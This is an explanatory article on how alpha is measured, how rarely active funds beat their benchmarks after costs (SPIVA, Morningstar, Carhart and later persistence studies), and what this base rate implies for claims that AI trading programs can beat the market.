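# Lasting outperformance in financial markets: how rare it is, and what that means for claims that AI can beat the market

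## What is alpha, and how would one know that it lasts?

Alpha is the part of an investment's return that its exposure to the market and other known risks does not explain. Investors pay active managers for it. Someone who wants only the stock market's return can buy an index fund, which holds the stocks in an index such as the S&P 500 at very low cost. An active fund charges more and employs people to choose stocks in the hope of doing better. Hedge funds, trading firms and, lately, sellers of AI trading programs similarly claim that their methods earn more than the risks alone would earn.

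### Returns, benchmarks and costs

An investment's return is its price change plus dividends, as a share of its starting value. A stock that begins the year at $100, pays a $2 dividend and ends at $110 has returned 12%. Whether 12% is good depends on what the investor could have earned elsewhere, so analysts compare a fund with a benchmark, usually an index or a passive fund of similar stocks.

Fees and trading costs reduce what investors earn from a manager's choices. A mutual fund charges most of its fees through its expense ratio, a yearly percentage of the money in the fund. Trading costs include commissions, the gap between the buying and selling price, and the amount by which a large order moves the price against the fund. "Gross" returns are usually those before fees and trading costs, and "net" returns are those after them, but research doesn't always follow this definition. Fama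 and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, calculate gross returns by adding the expense ratio back to net returns. They don't add back trading costs, because funds do not report them and estimates for single funds are too error-prone. A fund with positive gross alpha by their measure has therefore already covered its trading costs.

### The alpha regression

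Beta measures how much a portfolio's return tends to move with the market's. It is the covariance of the two returns divided by the variance of the market's return, so the market itself has a beta of 1. A fund with a beta of 1.3 rises by about 1.3% on average when the market rises by 1%, and falls by about 1.3% when the market falls by 1%. Stocks have returned more than safe assets over the long run, so a high beta tends to raise a fund's average return. The economist John Cochrane warns in lecture notes that a fund that borrows money, or simply holds high-beta stocks, will seem to outperform even if its manager has no skill.

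The economist Michael Jensen (1968), in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964*, found a way to remove this effect. Jensen started from the capital asset pricing model, a theory of the 1960s on which the expected return of any portfolio equals the risk-free rate (what short-term government debt pays) plus beta times the market's expected return above that rate. Jensen put actual returns in place of expected ones and added a constant:

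fund return − risk-free rate = alpha + beta × (market return − risk-free rate) + noise

To estimate alpha, one plots the fund's returns over many months against the market's (both above the risk-free rate) and fits the straight line that minimises the squared errors. The scatter around the line is noise. The slope is beta, and the value where the line crosses the vertical axis is alpha. A good stock-picker's errors average above zero, so Jensen included this constant term because forcing the line through the origin would rule out skill in advance. A portfolio picked at random and then held should have an alpha of about zero. Alpha can also be negative, for instance when a manager spends heavily on forecasts that fail.

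Suppose the risk-free rate is 4%, the market returns 12%, and a fund with a beta of 1.3 returns 15%. The fund beat the market by three percentage points. But the market returned 8 points more than the risk-free rate, so a fund with a beta of 1.3 should have returned 4 + 1.3 × 8 = 14.4%, and alpha is the remaining 0.6%. An investor could have earned the 14.4% without a manager by borrowing $30 at 4% for every $100 of savings and putting the $130 into an index fund. The index fund would gain $15.60 and the interest would cost $1.20, leaving $14.40. (Ordinary investors usually borrow at more than the risk-free rate, so their return would be a little lower.) If the fund's 15% is before a 1% fee, its net return is 14% and its net alpha is −0.4%. The fund still beat the market by two points, but its customers would have earned more by borrowing to invest in the index fund.

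Jensen also noted that a manager may try to time the market, raising beta before a rise and cutting it before a fall. If the manager is any good at this, the regression underestimates the fund's average beta and overestimates its alpha. Jensen accepted this bias because it would exaggerate any forecasting skill.

### Factors other than the market

Whole groups of stocks sometimes earn more than the market for years, and a fund can tilt toward such a group without any insight into single companies. The regression that Fama and French use therefore has more terms:

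fund return − risk-free rate = alpha + b × (market return − risk-free rate) + s × size + h × value + m × momentum + noise

Here "size" is the return on small companies minus the return on large ones. "Value" is the return on stocks that are cheap relative to the company's accounting worth, minus the return on expensive "growth" stocks. "Momentum" is the return on recent winners minus the return on recent losers, with stocks ranked by their returns over the eleven months ending one month before purchase. The coefficients s, h and m are the fund's factor exposures. The version without momentum is the three-factor model, and the full version is the four-factor model.

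The extra terms can change a fund's measured alpha a great deal. From 1984 to September 2006, the momentum factor averaged 0.79% a month, value 0.40% and size 0.03%. A fund with a momentum exposure of 0.3 would have earned about 2.8% a year from it, and a regression on the market alone would have counted most of that as alpha. Economists disagree about whether factors earn returns because they are risky or because investors misprice stocks. Fama and French argue that this makes no difference for measuring managers, because a diversified passive portfolio could have captured those returns either way.

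For example, Index Fund Advisors calculated that Fidelity Small Cap Growth beat the benchmark that the rating company Morningstar assigned to it by 2.99% a year, but that its alpha was 0.84% after adjusting for factors. The firm sells index investing, so it has an interest in the result. An alpha figure means little unless one knows which factors went into it. The adjustment is slightly unfair to funds because index and factor returns don't include trading costs, which every real portfolio incurs.

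### Sharpe ratio, tracking error and information ratio

The Sharpe ratio is the average annual return above the risk-free rate divided by the annual volatility (standard deviation) of that return. If the market in the example above has a volatility of 16%, its Sharpe ratio is 8 / 16 = 0.50. If the fund's noise term has a volatility of 6%, the fund's total volatility is about 21.6%, and its Sharpe ratio is 0.51 before the fee and 0.46 after it. Although the fund beat the market by three points, its Sharpe ratio was about the same as the market's before the fee and lower after it.

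That 6% is the fund's tracking error, the volatility of the part of its return that the factors do not explain. Alpha divided by tracking error is the information ratio, here 0.6 / 6 = 0.10. Kidd (2011), in *The Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio*, notes that a more common version divides the plain difference between the fund's return and the benchmark's by the volatility of that difference. For the same fund, that version gives 3 / 7.7 = 0.39, nearly four times as high, because it includes the reward for the fund's extra beta. The version based on alpha is the one relevant to skill, so "information ratio" means that version from here on.

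Kidd quotes a well-known textbook scale that rates a ratio of 0.50 as "good", 0.75 as "very good" and 1.0 as "exceptional". Kidd adds that a ten-year study found very few managers able to sustain 0.50, which suggests that the scale may be too demanding. According to Kidd, the profession tends to regard 0.20 or 0.30 as superior.

### How many years it takes

A fund's measured alpha is an average of noisy returns, and an average over a short period can land far from the truth. The usual gauge is the t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error. For alpha the standard error is roughly the tracking error divided by the square root of the number of years, so:

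t ≈ (alpha / tracking error) × √years = information ratio × √years

Harvey and Liu (2015) reverse this relation in *Backtesting*, dividing t by the square root of the sample's length to get the Sharpe ratio. The formula is approximate because it assumes that the noise is equally large every year and independent from year to year, and it ignores the small error from also estimating beta.

Researchers commonly treat a t-statistic of about 2 as significant in a single test. The number of years a fund needs to reach a t-statistic of 2 is (2 × tracking error / alpha)². A fund with 2% alpha and 6% tracking error needs (2 × 6 / 2)² = 36 years.

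| Alpha per year | Tracking error | Information ratio | Years to reach t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 6% | 0.10 | 400 |
| 1.04% | 6.44% | 0.16 | 153 |
| 2% | 6% | 0.33 | 36 |
| 3% | 6% | 0.50 | 16 |
| 6% | 6% | 1.00 | 4 |

The row with 153 years uses IFA's averages for the US mutual funds that beat their benchmarks from 2005 to 2024. IFA measures outperformance against a benchmark without adjusting for factors, so the true position is probably worse. The other rows are illustrations.

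Even these waits are optimistic. After 36 years, the fund with 2% alpha has an expected t of exactly 2, so its measured t would still fall short about half the time. It would need about 73 years for an 80% chance of reaching 2. Using daily data doesn't shorten the wait. It gives 250 times as many observations a year, but average daily alpha is 250 times smaller than annual alpha, while daily noise is smaller only by the square root of 250. The lower ratio of alpha to noise cancels the gain from more observations. The expected t rises only with more years of data or a higher information ratio.

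A manager with no skill can have an excellent short record by chance. The Australian investment site Firstlinks calculated that such a manager has a 17% chance of showing an information ratio of 1, which is "exceptional" on the textbook scale, after one year.

### Beating an index, having alpha, keeping it

People who say that a fund or a program "beats the market" may mean different things. They may mean that it returned more than an index over some period. Simple arithmetic can confirm this, and it can be true of a fund with negative alpha, as in the example above.

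They may mean that it has positive true alpha, which is a property of the process that generates the returns and can only be estimated. Cochrane, in *Fama and French Mutual Funds notes*, writes measured alpha as true alpha plus luck, where luck has a standard deviation equal to the tracking error divided by the square root of the number of years. With 6% tracking error and ten years of data, that standard deviation is about 1.9 percentage points a year, which is as large as most alphas anyone hopes to find.

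Or they may mean that the alpha will continue, which is what a buyer cares about. Past alpha, even if it was real, does not imply this. Cochrane's model assumes that a manager's skill is constant, an assumption described in the notes as "the key to measuring it". But measuring skill takes decades, and it is hard to believe that skill stays constant for that long, since managers retire and competitors learn. IFA remarks that a fund's 20-year record often belongs to three or four managers.

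Baron Partners, another fund in IFA's data, beat its benchmark by roughly 6 points a year over 20 years, but about 5.5 of those points came from 2020 alone. Whether it had alpha is unclear, since little of that outperformance was repeated in other years, and by the formula above the fund would need some 73 years to reach a t of 2.

Persistence is the tendency of past relative performance to predict later relative performance. The standard test ranks funds by past results, groups them by rank and checks whether the top groups still lead afterwards. Fama and French argue that rankings based on a few years of returns are mostly noise, so the "winners" are largely lucky funds and the test may find little persistence even if some managers are skilled.

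### Base rates

A base rate is the share of a comparable group that turned out to have some property, here lasting net alpha. The probability that a fund is skilled depends on this base rate as well as on the fund's t-statistic. A t-statistic of 2 means that a fund with zero true alpha would get a result at least that far from zero, in either direction, about 5% of the time. The IFA article misreads this as only a 5% chance that the record is luck. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this confusion among five common errors.

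Among 1,000 funds with no alpha, about 23 would score above t = 2 by luck. Fama and French estimate that about 2.3% of funds, also 23 in 1,000, have a true alpha above 2.5% a year before expenses. With a 6% tracking error and ten years of data, only about a third of those good funds would reach t = 2, so most of the high scores in such a population come from luck. The same score would be much better evidence of skill in a group where skill was common. For an AI trading program, the right comparison group is open to dispute. It could be compared with mutual funds, published trading strategies or professional traders, and the base rate of skill may differ among them.

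Many of the newest claims that AI can beat the market concern large language models, systems such as ChatGPT and Claude that learn from vast amounts of text. A language-model trading agent is a program that gives such a model market data and turns its replies into orders. *Macro Economists in the Machine* (2026) describes several such agents that together build a portfolio of exchange-traded funds linked to commodities. Because its sample is short and it compares several strategies, the paper treats its statistical tests as directional evidence, not as proof of lasting outperformance. This caution is reasonable because a strategy needs a higher information ratio to reach the same t-statistic in a shorter sample. Simulations of trading strategies commonly cover one to ten years, according to *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026). Reaching t = 2 takes an information ratio of 0.63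 over ten years and a ratio of 2 over one year.

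## How many active funds beat their benchmark after costs?

The most direct base rate for a claim to beat the market is the share of professional managers who have beaten it. Two firms measure this in the US twice a year. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the S&P 500, issues the SPIVA (S&P Indices Versus Active) scorecard, and the rating company Morningstar issues the Active/Passive Barometer. Both compare returns after fees, and neither estimates alpha. S&P has a financial interest in the results because it licenses its indexes to passive funds.

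### How S&P counts

For each category, S&P takes every actively managed US mutual fund that existed at the start of the period, except leveraged funds, using a University of Chicago database that keeps the records of funds that later closed. If a fund has several share classes with different fees, S&P counts only the class that holds the most money. The benchmark is the S&P 500 for funds that buy large companies, the S&P MidCap 400 for medium-sized ones and the S&P SmallCap 600 for small ones, with separate versions for growth and value funds. A fund succeeds only if it survived to the end of the period and returned more than its index, so a fund that closed or merged into another counts as an underperformer (Ganti, 2026, *Measuring the Managers*).

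The S&P 500 beat 65% of active large-cap funds in 2024, 79% in 2025 and 67% in the first half of 2026. The 2024 figure, from *SPIVA U.S. Scorecard* (Ganti, Edwards and colleagues), is close to the 64% average since 2001. The 2025 figure was the fourth worst in the scorecard's 25 years, according to *Active managers stumble again in 2025 as large caps dominate* (InvestmentNews, 2026). Most large-cap funds beat the index in only three of those years (2005, 2007 and 2009).

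The half-year figure from Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026), in *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026*, deserves little weight on its own. Midway through 2025 the share was 54%, and Ganti, Di Gioia and Didio (2025), in *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2025*, thought managers were on track for their best year since 2022, but by December the share had risen to 79%.

Over longer periods the share rises. These are the large-cap figures from the scorecard for the end of 2024:

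| Period | Trailed the S&P 500 or closed | Still existed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 65% | 98% |
| 5 years | 76% | 87% |
| 10 years | 84% | 65% |
| 15 years | 90% | 48% |
| 20 years | 92% | 33% |

The share of funds that trail the index would rise over longer periods even if managers never got worse, because good and bad luck average out while the average shortfall remains. Over the 20 years, the average large-cap fund returned 8.5% a year, about 1.9 points less than the index's 10.4%. If every fund had this expected shortfall and a tracking error of 6%, luck would put 38% of them ahead of the index after one year, 16% after ten years and 8% after twenty. The real figures are 35%, 16% and 8%. The match is partly coincidence, since real funds differ in skill and S&P counts closed funds as failures. Still, the one-year success rate is a poor guide to a fund's chances over a decade.

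### What happens to the funds that closed

S&P began its 20-year count with 774 large-cap funds. About 255 still existed at the end, and 62 of those had beaten the index. Counting only the surviving funds would give a success rate of 24%, three times the true rate of 8%. This survivorship bias has little effect over one year, when only 2% of funds disappear.

But some funds close while they are ahead of their benchmark. Powell, who works for the index-fund adviser IFA, reports that Morningstar's Jeffrey Ptak checked 78 high-yield bond funds that closed over a 20-year period and found that 32 were ahead when they closed. Powell argues that giving such funds credit would bring back survivorship bias. That seems too strong, because a count that includes a closed fund's returns up to its closure still includes the fund. However, more than half of the 32 lasted less than half the period, and a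 few good years are weak evidence about performance over 20. S&P's rule suits an investor who wanted a fund to hold for 20 years, but it overstates how many managers were doing badly.

### Comparing funds with real index funds

An index has no costs but an index fund does, so Morningstar compares active funds with the average passive fund in the same category. Its success rate is the share of active funds that survived and beat that average.

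Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026) covers about 9,200 funds with $29 trillion in assets. Just over 40% of active funds beat their passive peers in the year to June 2026, and 25% did over ten years. The ten-year figure includes bond funds, 45% of which beat their passive peers. The ten-year rate was 13% for US large-cap stock funds and about 5% for large-cap growth funds, according to InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026). Of the large-cap growth funds that existed two decades ago, 66% closed and fewer than 1% beat their passive peers.

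One would expect real index funds to be easier to beat than an index. To check, one can set S&P's figures for the ten years to December 2025 beside those that Armour, Gorbatikov and Kowara (2026), in *US Active/Passive Barometer*, give for the same period:

| Large-cap funds | S&P index, return per year | Funds that beat it | Passive funds, return per year | Funds that beat them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
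| Core or blend | 14.8% | 7% | 14.5% | 8% |
| Growth | 17.0% | 8% | 17.9% | 4% |
| Value | 11.7% | 12% | 11.2% | 20% |

Changing the benchmark makes almost no difference in the core category, but it nearly doubles the success rate in value and halves it in growth. The success rate falls in growth because the money in passive growth funds earned 0.9 points a year more than S&P's growth index, presumably by tracking other indexes. The two firms also classify funds differently, which may account for some of the gaps. Pareto Asset Management, an active manager, complains in *Fund-grading forensics* that S&P's technical choices all seem to favour passive funds, but S&P's choice of growth index favours active ones.

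Morningstar's definition of success uses the asset-weighted average of the passive funds, which gives big funds more weight, but a later paragraph describes counting the active funds that beat the equal-weighted average. In the large growth category, those averages were 17.9% and 16.0% a year, respectively, so it matters which one Morningstar used.

### Why the share swings from year to year

In the first half of 2025, only 25% of mid-cap funds and 22% of small-cap funds trailed their indexes. A year later, 74% of mid-cap funds and 69% of small-cap funds trailed. Changes in managers' skill are unlikely to explain such a large swing in so short a time.

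A better explanation is that funds hold stocks from outside their benchmark. For example, a small-cap fund might keep 85% of its money in the small-cap index and 15% in the S&P 500, with no stock picking in either part. In the first half of 2025 the S&P 500 beat the small-cap index by 10 points, so this fund beat its benchmark by 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 points before fees. In the first half of 2026 small companies returned 24% and the S&P 500 returned 10%, so the same portfolio trailed by 0.15 × 14 = 2.1 points.

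S&P's analysts say only that this may have helped, and their scorecards contain no data on what the funds held. The results partly support them. In 2024 the S&P 500 beat small companies by 16 points, and the share of small-cap funds that trailed their benchmark fell to 30%, then the lowest in the scorecard's history. Mid-cap funds had a similar opportunity that year, when the S&P 500 beat mid-sized companies by 11 points, but 62% of them trailed.

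Emerging-market funds don't fit the explanation. Only 38% of them trailed their benchmark in the first half of 2026. That benchmark beat developed markets by 13 percentage points, so holding developed-market stocks would have hurt them. They must have gained from their choice of countries or companies within emerging markets, and six months is too short to tell whether that was skill. Morningstar's success rate for this category rose from 22% in 2024 to 64% in 2025.

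Active large-cap managers tend to hold less of the biggest companies than the index does, which often hurts them when those companies lead the market. In 2024 the five largest stocks supplied 45% of the S&P 500's return, and only 28% of its members beat it. In Denmark in 2025, the drug maker Novo Nordisk, by far the heaviest stock in the index, did badly for a second year, and every active Danish equity fund beat the index, according to Edwards, Di Gioia and colleagues in *SPIVA Europe Scorecard*. In the same year 97% of funds that buy small British companies trailed their benchmark. Some of the poor record of US large-cap managers therefore comes from holding too little of the giant companies during a decade when those companies did well. In any case, only 4.5% of large-cap funds remained in the top half of the rankings over five years, according to Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues.

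### Do fees explain all of it?

Active investors together own roughly the whole market, so their costs pull their average return below the market's. If fees were the only problem, about half of managers should beat the index before fees.

*SPIVA Institutional Scorecard* (Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty) covers institutional accounts, which managers run for pension funds and other large clients. In 2025, 67% of large-cap accounts trailed the S&P 500 before fees. The average account returned 16.2%, and the index returned 17.9%. Closures cannot explain why so many trailed, because only about 2% of the accounts disappeared that year. The managers report these data themselves, so any resulting bias should make their returns look better.

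The ten-year figures, to December 2025, show where fees do matter:

| Group | Trailed before fees | Trailed after fees |
|---|---|---|
| Large-cap mutual funds | 78% | 86% |
| Large-cap institutional accounts | 82% | 87% |
| Small-cap mutual funds | 56% | 76% |
| All stock mutual funds | 71% | 87% |
| All bond mutual funds | 38% | 73% |

The before-fee figures for mutual funds cover fewer funds (605 instead of 937 in the large-cap group), so the two columns are not perfectly comparable. Still, most bond funds beat their benchmarks before fees but trail them once fees are deducted. Most US large-cap stock funds trail their benchmarks even before fees. Trading costs, fund closures and relatively small holdings of the largest companies probably explain much of the remaining underperformance.

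The best result for active managers here is in small-cap institutional accounts. Before fees, their average return over the ten years was 10.8% a year, one point above the index. About 37% of the accounts closed, 42% survived and beat the index, and 21% survived and trailed it. Two in three survivors therefore beat the index, but S&P reports that 58% of accounts "underperformed" because it includes those that closed. The extra return may reflect skill, but the S&P 500 beat small companies by 5 points a year over that decade, so an account with a fifth of its money in large stocks would have gained the same extra point. After fees, 69% of small-cap accounts trailed or closed.

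Active funds with lower fees also succeed more often. Morningstar found that 33% of the cheapest fifth succeeded over ten years, compared with 20% of the most expensive fifth.

### Counting funds or counting dollars

S&P's SPIVA scorecard gives a fund with $10 million the same weight as one with $10 billion. In 2026 the finance professors Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley argued that this and two other choices make SPIVA too negative. They instead weighted funds by assets, compared them with real passive funds and credited closed funds with their returns up to closure. The Investment Adviser Association, a trade body, commissioned the study and lists these changes in its press release, *Active Management Performs Much Better Than SPIVA U.S. Scorecard States* (2026).

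*Investment scorecard 'systematically' understates active performance, study says*, in Financial Planning, reports that 92% of US stock funds trailed over 20 years by S&P's method, while 55% of assets trailed by the study's method. For bonds over ten years, the figures were 71% and 37%. S&P replied that managers claim to beat the market, not a basket of index funds, and that counting each fund equally measures managers whatever their size. Riley told The Daily Upside that S&P calculates its statistics correctly but that they are poorly suited to investors' decisions.

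Both sides have a point, because equal weighting measures how the average fund did, while asset weighting measures how investors' money did. In S&P's data for 2025, 82.5% of large-cap core funds trailed the S&P 500, yet the category's asset-weighted return was 19.7%, almost two points above the index. Its equal-weighted return was 14.3%, and the gap between the two averages was the widest since 2008.

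Weighting funds by assets is less useful than counting them for judging how common skill is. According to Powell, Ptak found that the largest 1% of funds held about 34% of the assets and charged roughly half as much as the smallest quarter, so the weighting partly measures low fees. Funds also grow after good years, so weighting by their later size makes results look better. The count of funds is the closer comparison for a new strategy whose seller claims skill. Even on the professors' figures, more than half of the money in active US stock funds trailed its benchmarks.

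### Trailing an index and having negative alpha

A fund can also trail its index while having positive alpha. If the risk-free rate is again 4% and the market returns 12%, a cautious fund with a beta of 0.8 that returns 11% trails the market by one percentage point. But its beta alone would have earned 10.4%, so its alpha is 0.6%. S&P would count this fund as a failure, and an index fund with a tiny fee would usually fail its test too.

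If cautious funds of this kind were common, adjusting for risk should improve the record. In the risk-adjusted version of the S&P Dow Jones Indices scorecard, 95% of large-cap funds trailed over 20 years and 98% over 15 years, compared with 92% and 90% without the adjustment. Small-cap funds did slightly better after the adjustment, with 89% trailing over 20 years instead of 91%. The adjustment is cruder than an alpha regression because it does not remove a fund's exposure to small, cheap or recently rising stocks. The 8% of large-cap funds that beat the S&P 500 over 20 years may therefore include lucky funds and funds that took more risk, and some of the other 92% probably had positive alpha.

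## Do winning funds keep winning?

In any year a minority of funds beat their indexes, and investors could profit if the same funds kept winning. In the early 1990s several studies found that they did, at least for one to three years, and some economists credited the managers with "hot hands". *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (Carhart, 1997) attributed most of this pattern to factors other than the managers' skill.

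### Carhart's explanation

Carhart collected the monthly returns of 1,892 US stock funds from 1962 to 1993, including the third that had closed by the end of 1993. As of each January 1, Carhart sorted the funds into ten equal groups by their return over the previous year, after expenses, and calculated what an investor would have earned by holding all the funds in each group for the next year.

The top tenth of funds went on to beat the bottom tenth by 0.67% a month, or about 8% a year. That was about a third of the 24-point gap in the year used to rank them. The two groups had almost the same beta, so adjusting for the market alone did not change the gap. The top tenth had an alpha of 0.22% a month and the bottom tenth had −0.45%.

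Carhart then added size, value and momentum to the regression. The top tenth of funds had a momentum exposure of 0.29 and the bottom tenth had −0.09, while the momentum factor returned 0.82% a month. Momentum accounts for almost half of the monthly gap between them, or (0.29 + 0.09) × 0.82 = 0.31 percentage points. After adjusting for all four factors, the top tenth's alpha was −0.12% a month.

| Points per year | Top tenth minus bottom tenth | Top tenth minus second-worst tenth |
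|---|---|---|
| Gap in return | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Size, value and momentum | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Expense ratios and trading costs | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Unexplained | 1.7 | 0.1 |

Nearly all of the unexplained gap comes from the worst of the ten groups of funds, which did much worse than its factor exposures and costs imply. The other nine groups show almost no sign that managers could repeat a good year through skill.

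Most of the winners did not pursue momentum deliberately. Among hundreds of funds, some will happen to hold many of last year's rising stocks, and those that keep them benefit from momentum without paying to trade. More than 80% of the funds in the top tenth dropped out of it each year, and the group's advantage was mostly gone after one year. Funds that consistently held a momentum tilt did not earn much more than funds with the opposite tilt, which Carhart attributes to the momentum funds' higher expenses and trading costs.

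A single year's return is a noisy measure of skill, so Carhart also ranked funds by their four-factor alpha over three years. This test gives the paper's strongest evidence of skill. In the following year, the top tenth of funds had an alpha of about 0.10% a month before expenses and estimated trading costs, and 0.02% after them, which is indistinguishable from zero. The best managers may have picked stocks well enough to cover their own costs, but not well enough to give investors an excess return. Carhart was cautious even about this result because he used the same model to rank the funds and to measure their later performance, so any flaw in the model would look like persistence.

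### The same test after 1993

Choi and Zhao (2021), in *Carhart (1997) Mutual Fund Performance Persistence Disappears Out of Sample*, repeated the test on Carhart's period and then on the next 25 years. Their figures, in percent per month, are:

| | Carhart, 1963–1993 | Choi and Zhao, 1963–1993 | Choi and Zhao, 1994–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return gap, top minus bottom tenth | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
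| Top tenth's alpha, market only | 0.22 | 0.33 | −0.04 |
| Bottom tenth's alpha, market only | −0.45 | −0.42 | −0.26 |
| Top tenth's alpha, four factors | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.19 |
| Bottom tenth's alpha, four factors | −0.40 | −0.28 | −0.16 |

Choi and Zhao give three reasons for the change. First, momentum and value stocks became less rewarding. The momentum factor's market-adjusted alpha fell from 0.84% to 0.62% a month, and the value factor's fell from 0.58% to 0.21%. Second, past winners leaned toward these stocks slightly less than before, although that change is small enough to be chance. Third, the winners' four-factor alpha, which adjusts for their style, became significantly negative.

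The decline began before Carhart published. Choi and Zhao measured the gap in market-adjusted alpha from each possible starting year to 2018. The gap is statistically significant for every starting year before 1980 but for only one later year, 1982. Most of the evidence for persistence therefore comes from the 1960s and 1970s.

"Disappears" is a little strong. A gap of 0.27% a month is still more than 3% a year, and with a t-statistic of 1.21, we can't rule out a gap as large as the one Carhart found. The drop from 0.75 to 0.27 has a t-statistic of only about 1.7, based on the table. But the top tenth's own result matters more to fund buyers, because they can't easily bet against the bottom tenth. After 1993, the top tenth did slightly worse than the market.

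### Persistence that lasts a quarter

Some studies look for skill that fades within months. Bollen and Busse, in *Short-Term Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, used the daily returns of 230 funds from 1985 to 1995. Daily data let them estimate each fund's factor exposures every quarter, which is not possible with only three monthly returns. They ranked the funds by alpha each quarter and measured their alpha in the next. The top tenth had an average alpha of 4.76% in the ranking quarter and 0.39% in the following quarter, when the bottom tenth averaged −0.77%.

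About a twelfth of the winners' alpha persisted. An investor who moved into the new top tenth of funds every quarter would have earned roughly 1.6% a year in alpha before transaction costs and taxes, and Bollen and Busse doubt that much would remain after them.

The 0.39% also depends on estimating the funds' exposures afresh each quarter. When Bollen and Busse joined the quarters into one series and estimated a single set of exposures, as Carhart did, the alpha vanished. The top funds tended to have less exposure to the factors in the quarters when the factors did well. The quarterly estimates don't capture this bad timing, but it would have reduced an investor's returns. In raw returns, the top tenth beat the average fund by only about 0.25% a quarter.

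More recently, Morningstar's *What Short-Term Fund Performance Tells Us About Future Returns* found persistence over a similar horizon among nearly 9,000 US funds. An active fund in the top quarter of its category had a just under 30% chance of ranking there again over the next one, three or six months. Over a full year the chance was 24.7%, according to *The performance persistence myth* (Powell, 2025), which reports on the same study. Luck alone would give slightly less than 25%, since some funds close or change category.

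LeCompte's *Performance Persistence for Some Mutual Funds?* summarises a 2014 paper which found that top funds kept their lead into the next quarter only if they bought small-cap or mid-cap value stocks. Investors may compete less over smaller companies, but a search through many fund styles will also turn up a few that seem to show persistence by luck. *Real-Time Predictability of Mutual Fund Performance Predictors* tests 12 known predictors of fund performance using only what an investor would have known at the time. Choosing funds with machine learning gave better results, and recent short-term performance was the main reason.

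That finding deserves some weight because it comes from a test designed to avoid hindsight. But Jones and Mo (2021), in *Out-of-Sample Performance of Mutual Fund Predictors*, found that earlier predictors of fund alpha lost at least half their power after the period in which researchers discovered them.

### The Persistence Scorecard and chance

S&P Dow Jones Indices runs a simpler test every year. It ranks funds by return, without adjusting for factors, and counts how many stay near the top. The latest results are in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* (Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, May 2026).

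If rankings were random, a fund in the top quartile in 2021 would have a 25% chance of being there again in each later year, so its chance of staying for all four would be 0.25⁴ = 0.39%. For the top half the figure is 0.5⁴ = 6.25%. The scorecard's percentages convert into these numbers of funds:

| Funds at the top in 2021 that stayed there every year through 2025 | Top quartile | Top half |
|---|---|---|
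| Large-cap | 0 of 164 | 15 of 334 (4.5%) |
| Mid-cap | 0 of 61 | 10 of 122 (8.2%) |
| Small-cap | 3 of 124 (2.4%) | 24 of 246 (9.8%) |
| Multi-cap | 0 of 120 | 16 of 244 (6.6%) |
| All domestic funds ranked together | 0 of 505 | 80 of 1,010 (7.9%) |
| Chance | 0.39% | 6.25% |

Ganti and colleagues stress that large-cap funds did worse than random, but only the top half of them did, and every other group in that column did slightly better than random. The large-cap result is also weak evidence, since chance would have left about 21 funds instead of 15, and luck could easily produce a difference of six. The 6.25% benchmark is slightly too high as well, because a fund that closes cannot repeat. In the scorecard's comparison of two five-year periods, about 12% of large-cap funds closed or merged during the second one, and the same pace over four years would lower the benchmark to about 5.6%.

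The zeros in the top-quartile column are even less informative. By luck alone, each of the 164 large-cap funds would have a 0.39% chance of staying in the top quartile for four more years, so the expected number is 0.6 and the most likely number is zero. Zero would also be likely if some of the managers were good. Suppose a fund has a true edge of 2% a year over the median fund, and its relative return has a volatility of 6%, like that of its peers. It would finish in the top half in 63% of years, so after one such year it would have a 16% chance of four more. Its chance of four more years in the top quartile would be about 2%, so a fund this good would usually fail either test.

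Advisor Perspectives' summary of the scorecard, *S&P Persistence Scorecard Reveals Universal Struggles for Active Strategies* (2026), gives 0.46% as the share of domestic top-quartile funds that stayed in the top quartile, but the scorecard's table gives 0.00%. The 0.46% figure can't be right, because 0.46% of 505 funds would be 2.3 funds.

### How one market trend makes repeat winners

One result in the same scorecard looks like strong evidence of skill. Of the 173 large-cap funds in the top quartile in 2023, 50 (29%) stayed there in both 2024 and 2025, against 6.25% expected by chance. Of the large-cap funds in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there in both years, against 25% expected by chance.

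But the previous edition showed the opposite. According to *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2024*, by Di Gioia, Ganti and Malinowski, none of the large-cap funds in the top quartile in 2022 stayed there through 2024, and only 9% of those in the top half stayed in the top half. Managers' skill can't have gone from none to a great deal between two three-year periods that share two years.

The starting year explains the difference better. Shares of the biggest technology companies fell hard in 2022. The largest companies then led the market in 2023 (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 2024), in 2024, and in 2025 (InvestmentNews). A fund that held a lot of these stocks would have ranked high three years running even if its manager made no new decisions. A fund that avoided them would have done well in 2022 and badly afterwards.

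The five-year figures show the same turning point. Of the 334 large-cap funds in the top half in 2021, 196 were still there after 2022 but only 23 after 2023. The ranking then became more stable, and 15 of those 23 stayed in the top half through 2025. S&P doesn't publish the funds' holdings, so the role of technology stocks is an inference, but something most of the funds had in common must have reversed in 2023.

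An extreme example shows how misleading a single scorecard can be. Suppose half of all funds lean toward big technology companies, the other half lean away, and this alone decides which funds finish in the top half each year. If a coin toss decided which group did better each year, the share of top-half funds that stayed there for two more years would be 100% a quarter of the time and 0% otherwise. The long-run average would be 25%, as chance predicts, but no single scorecard would show that figure.

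A strong lean toward one investment style can raise a fund's long-run average rate of staying in the top quartile, because the fund tends to finish near the top or near the bottom. If it reached the top quartile in half of all years, it would stay there for two more years 25% of the time without any skill, four times the rate expected by chance. A repeat rate of 29% is therefore less impressive than it looks. An AI trading program's record is also less impressive than it looks if all of its live trading falls within a single market trend.

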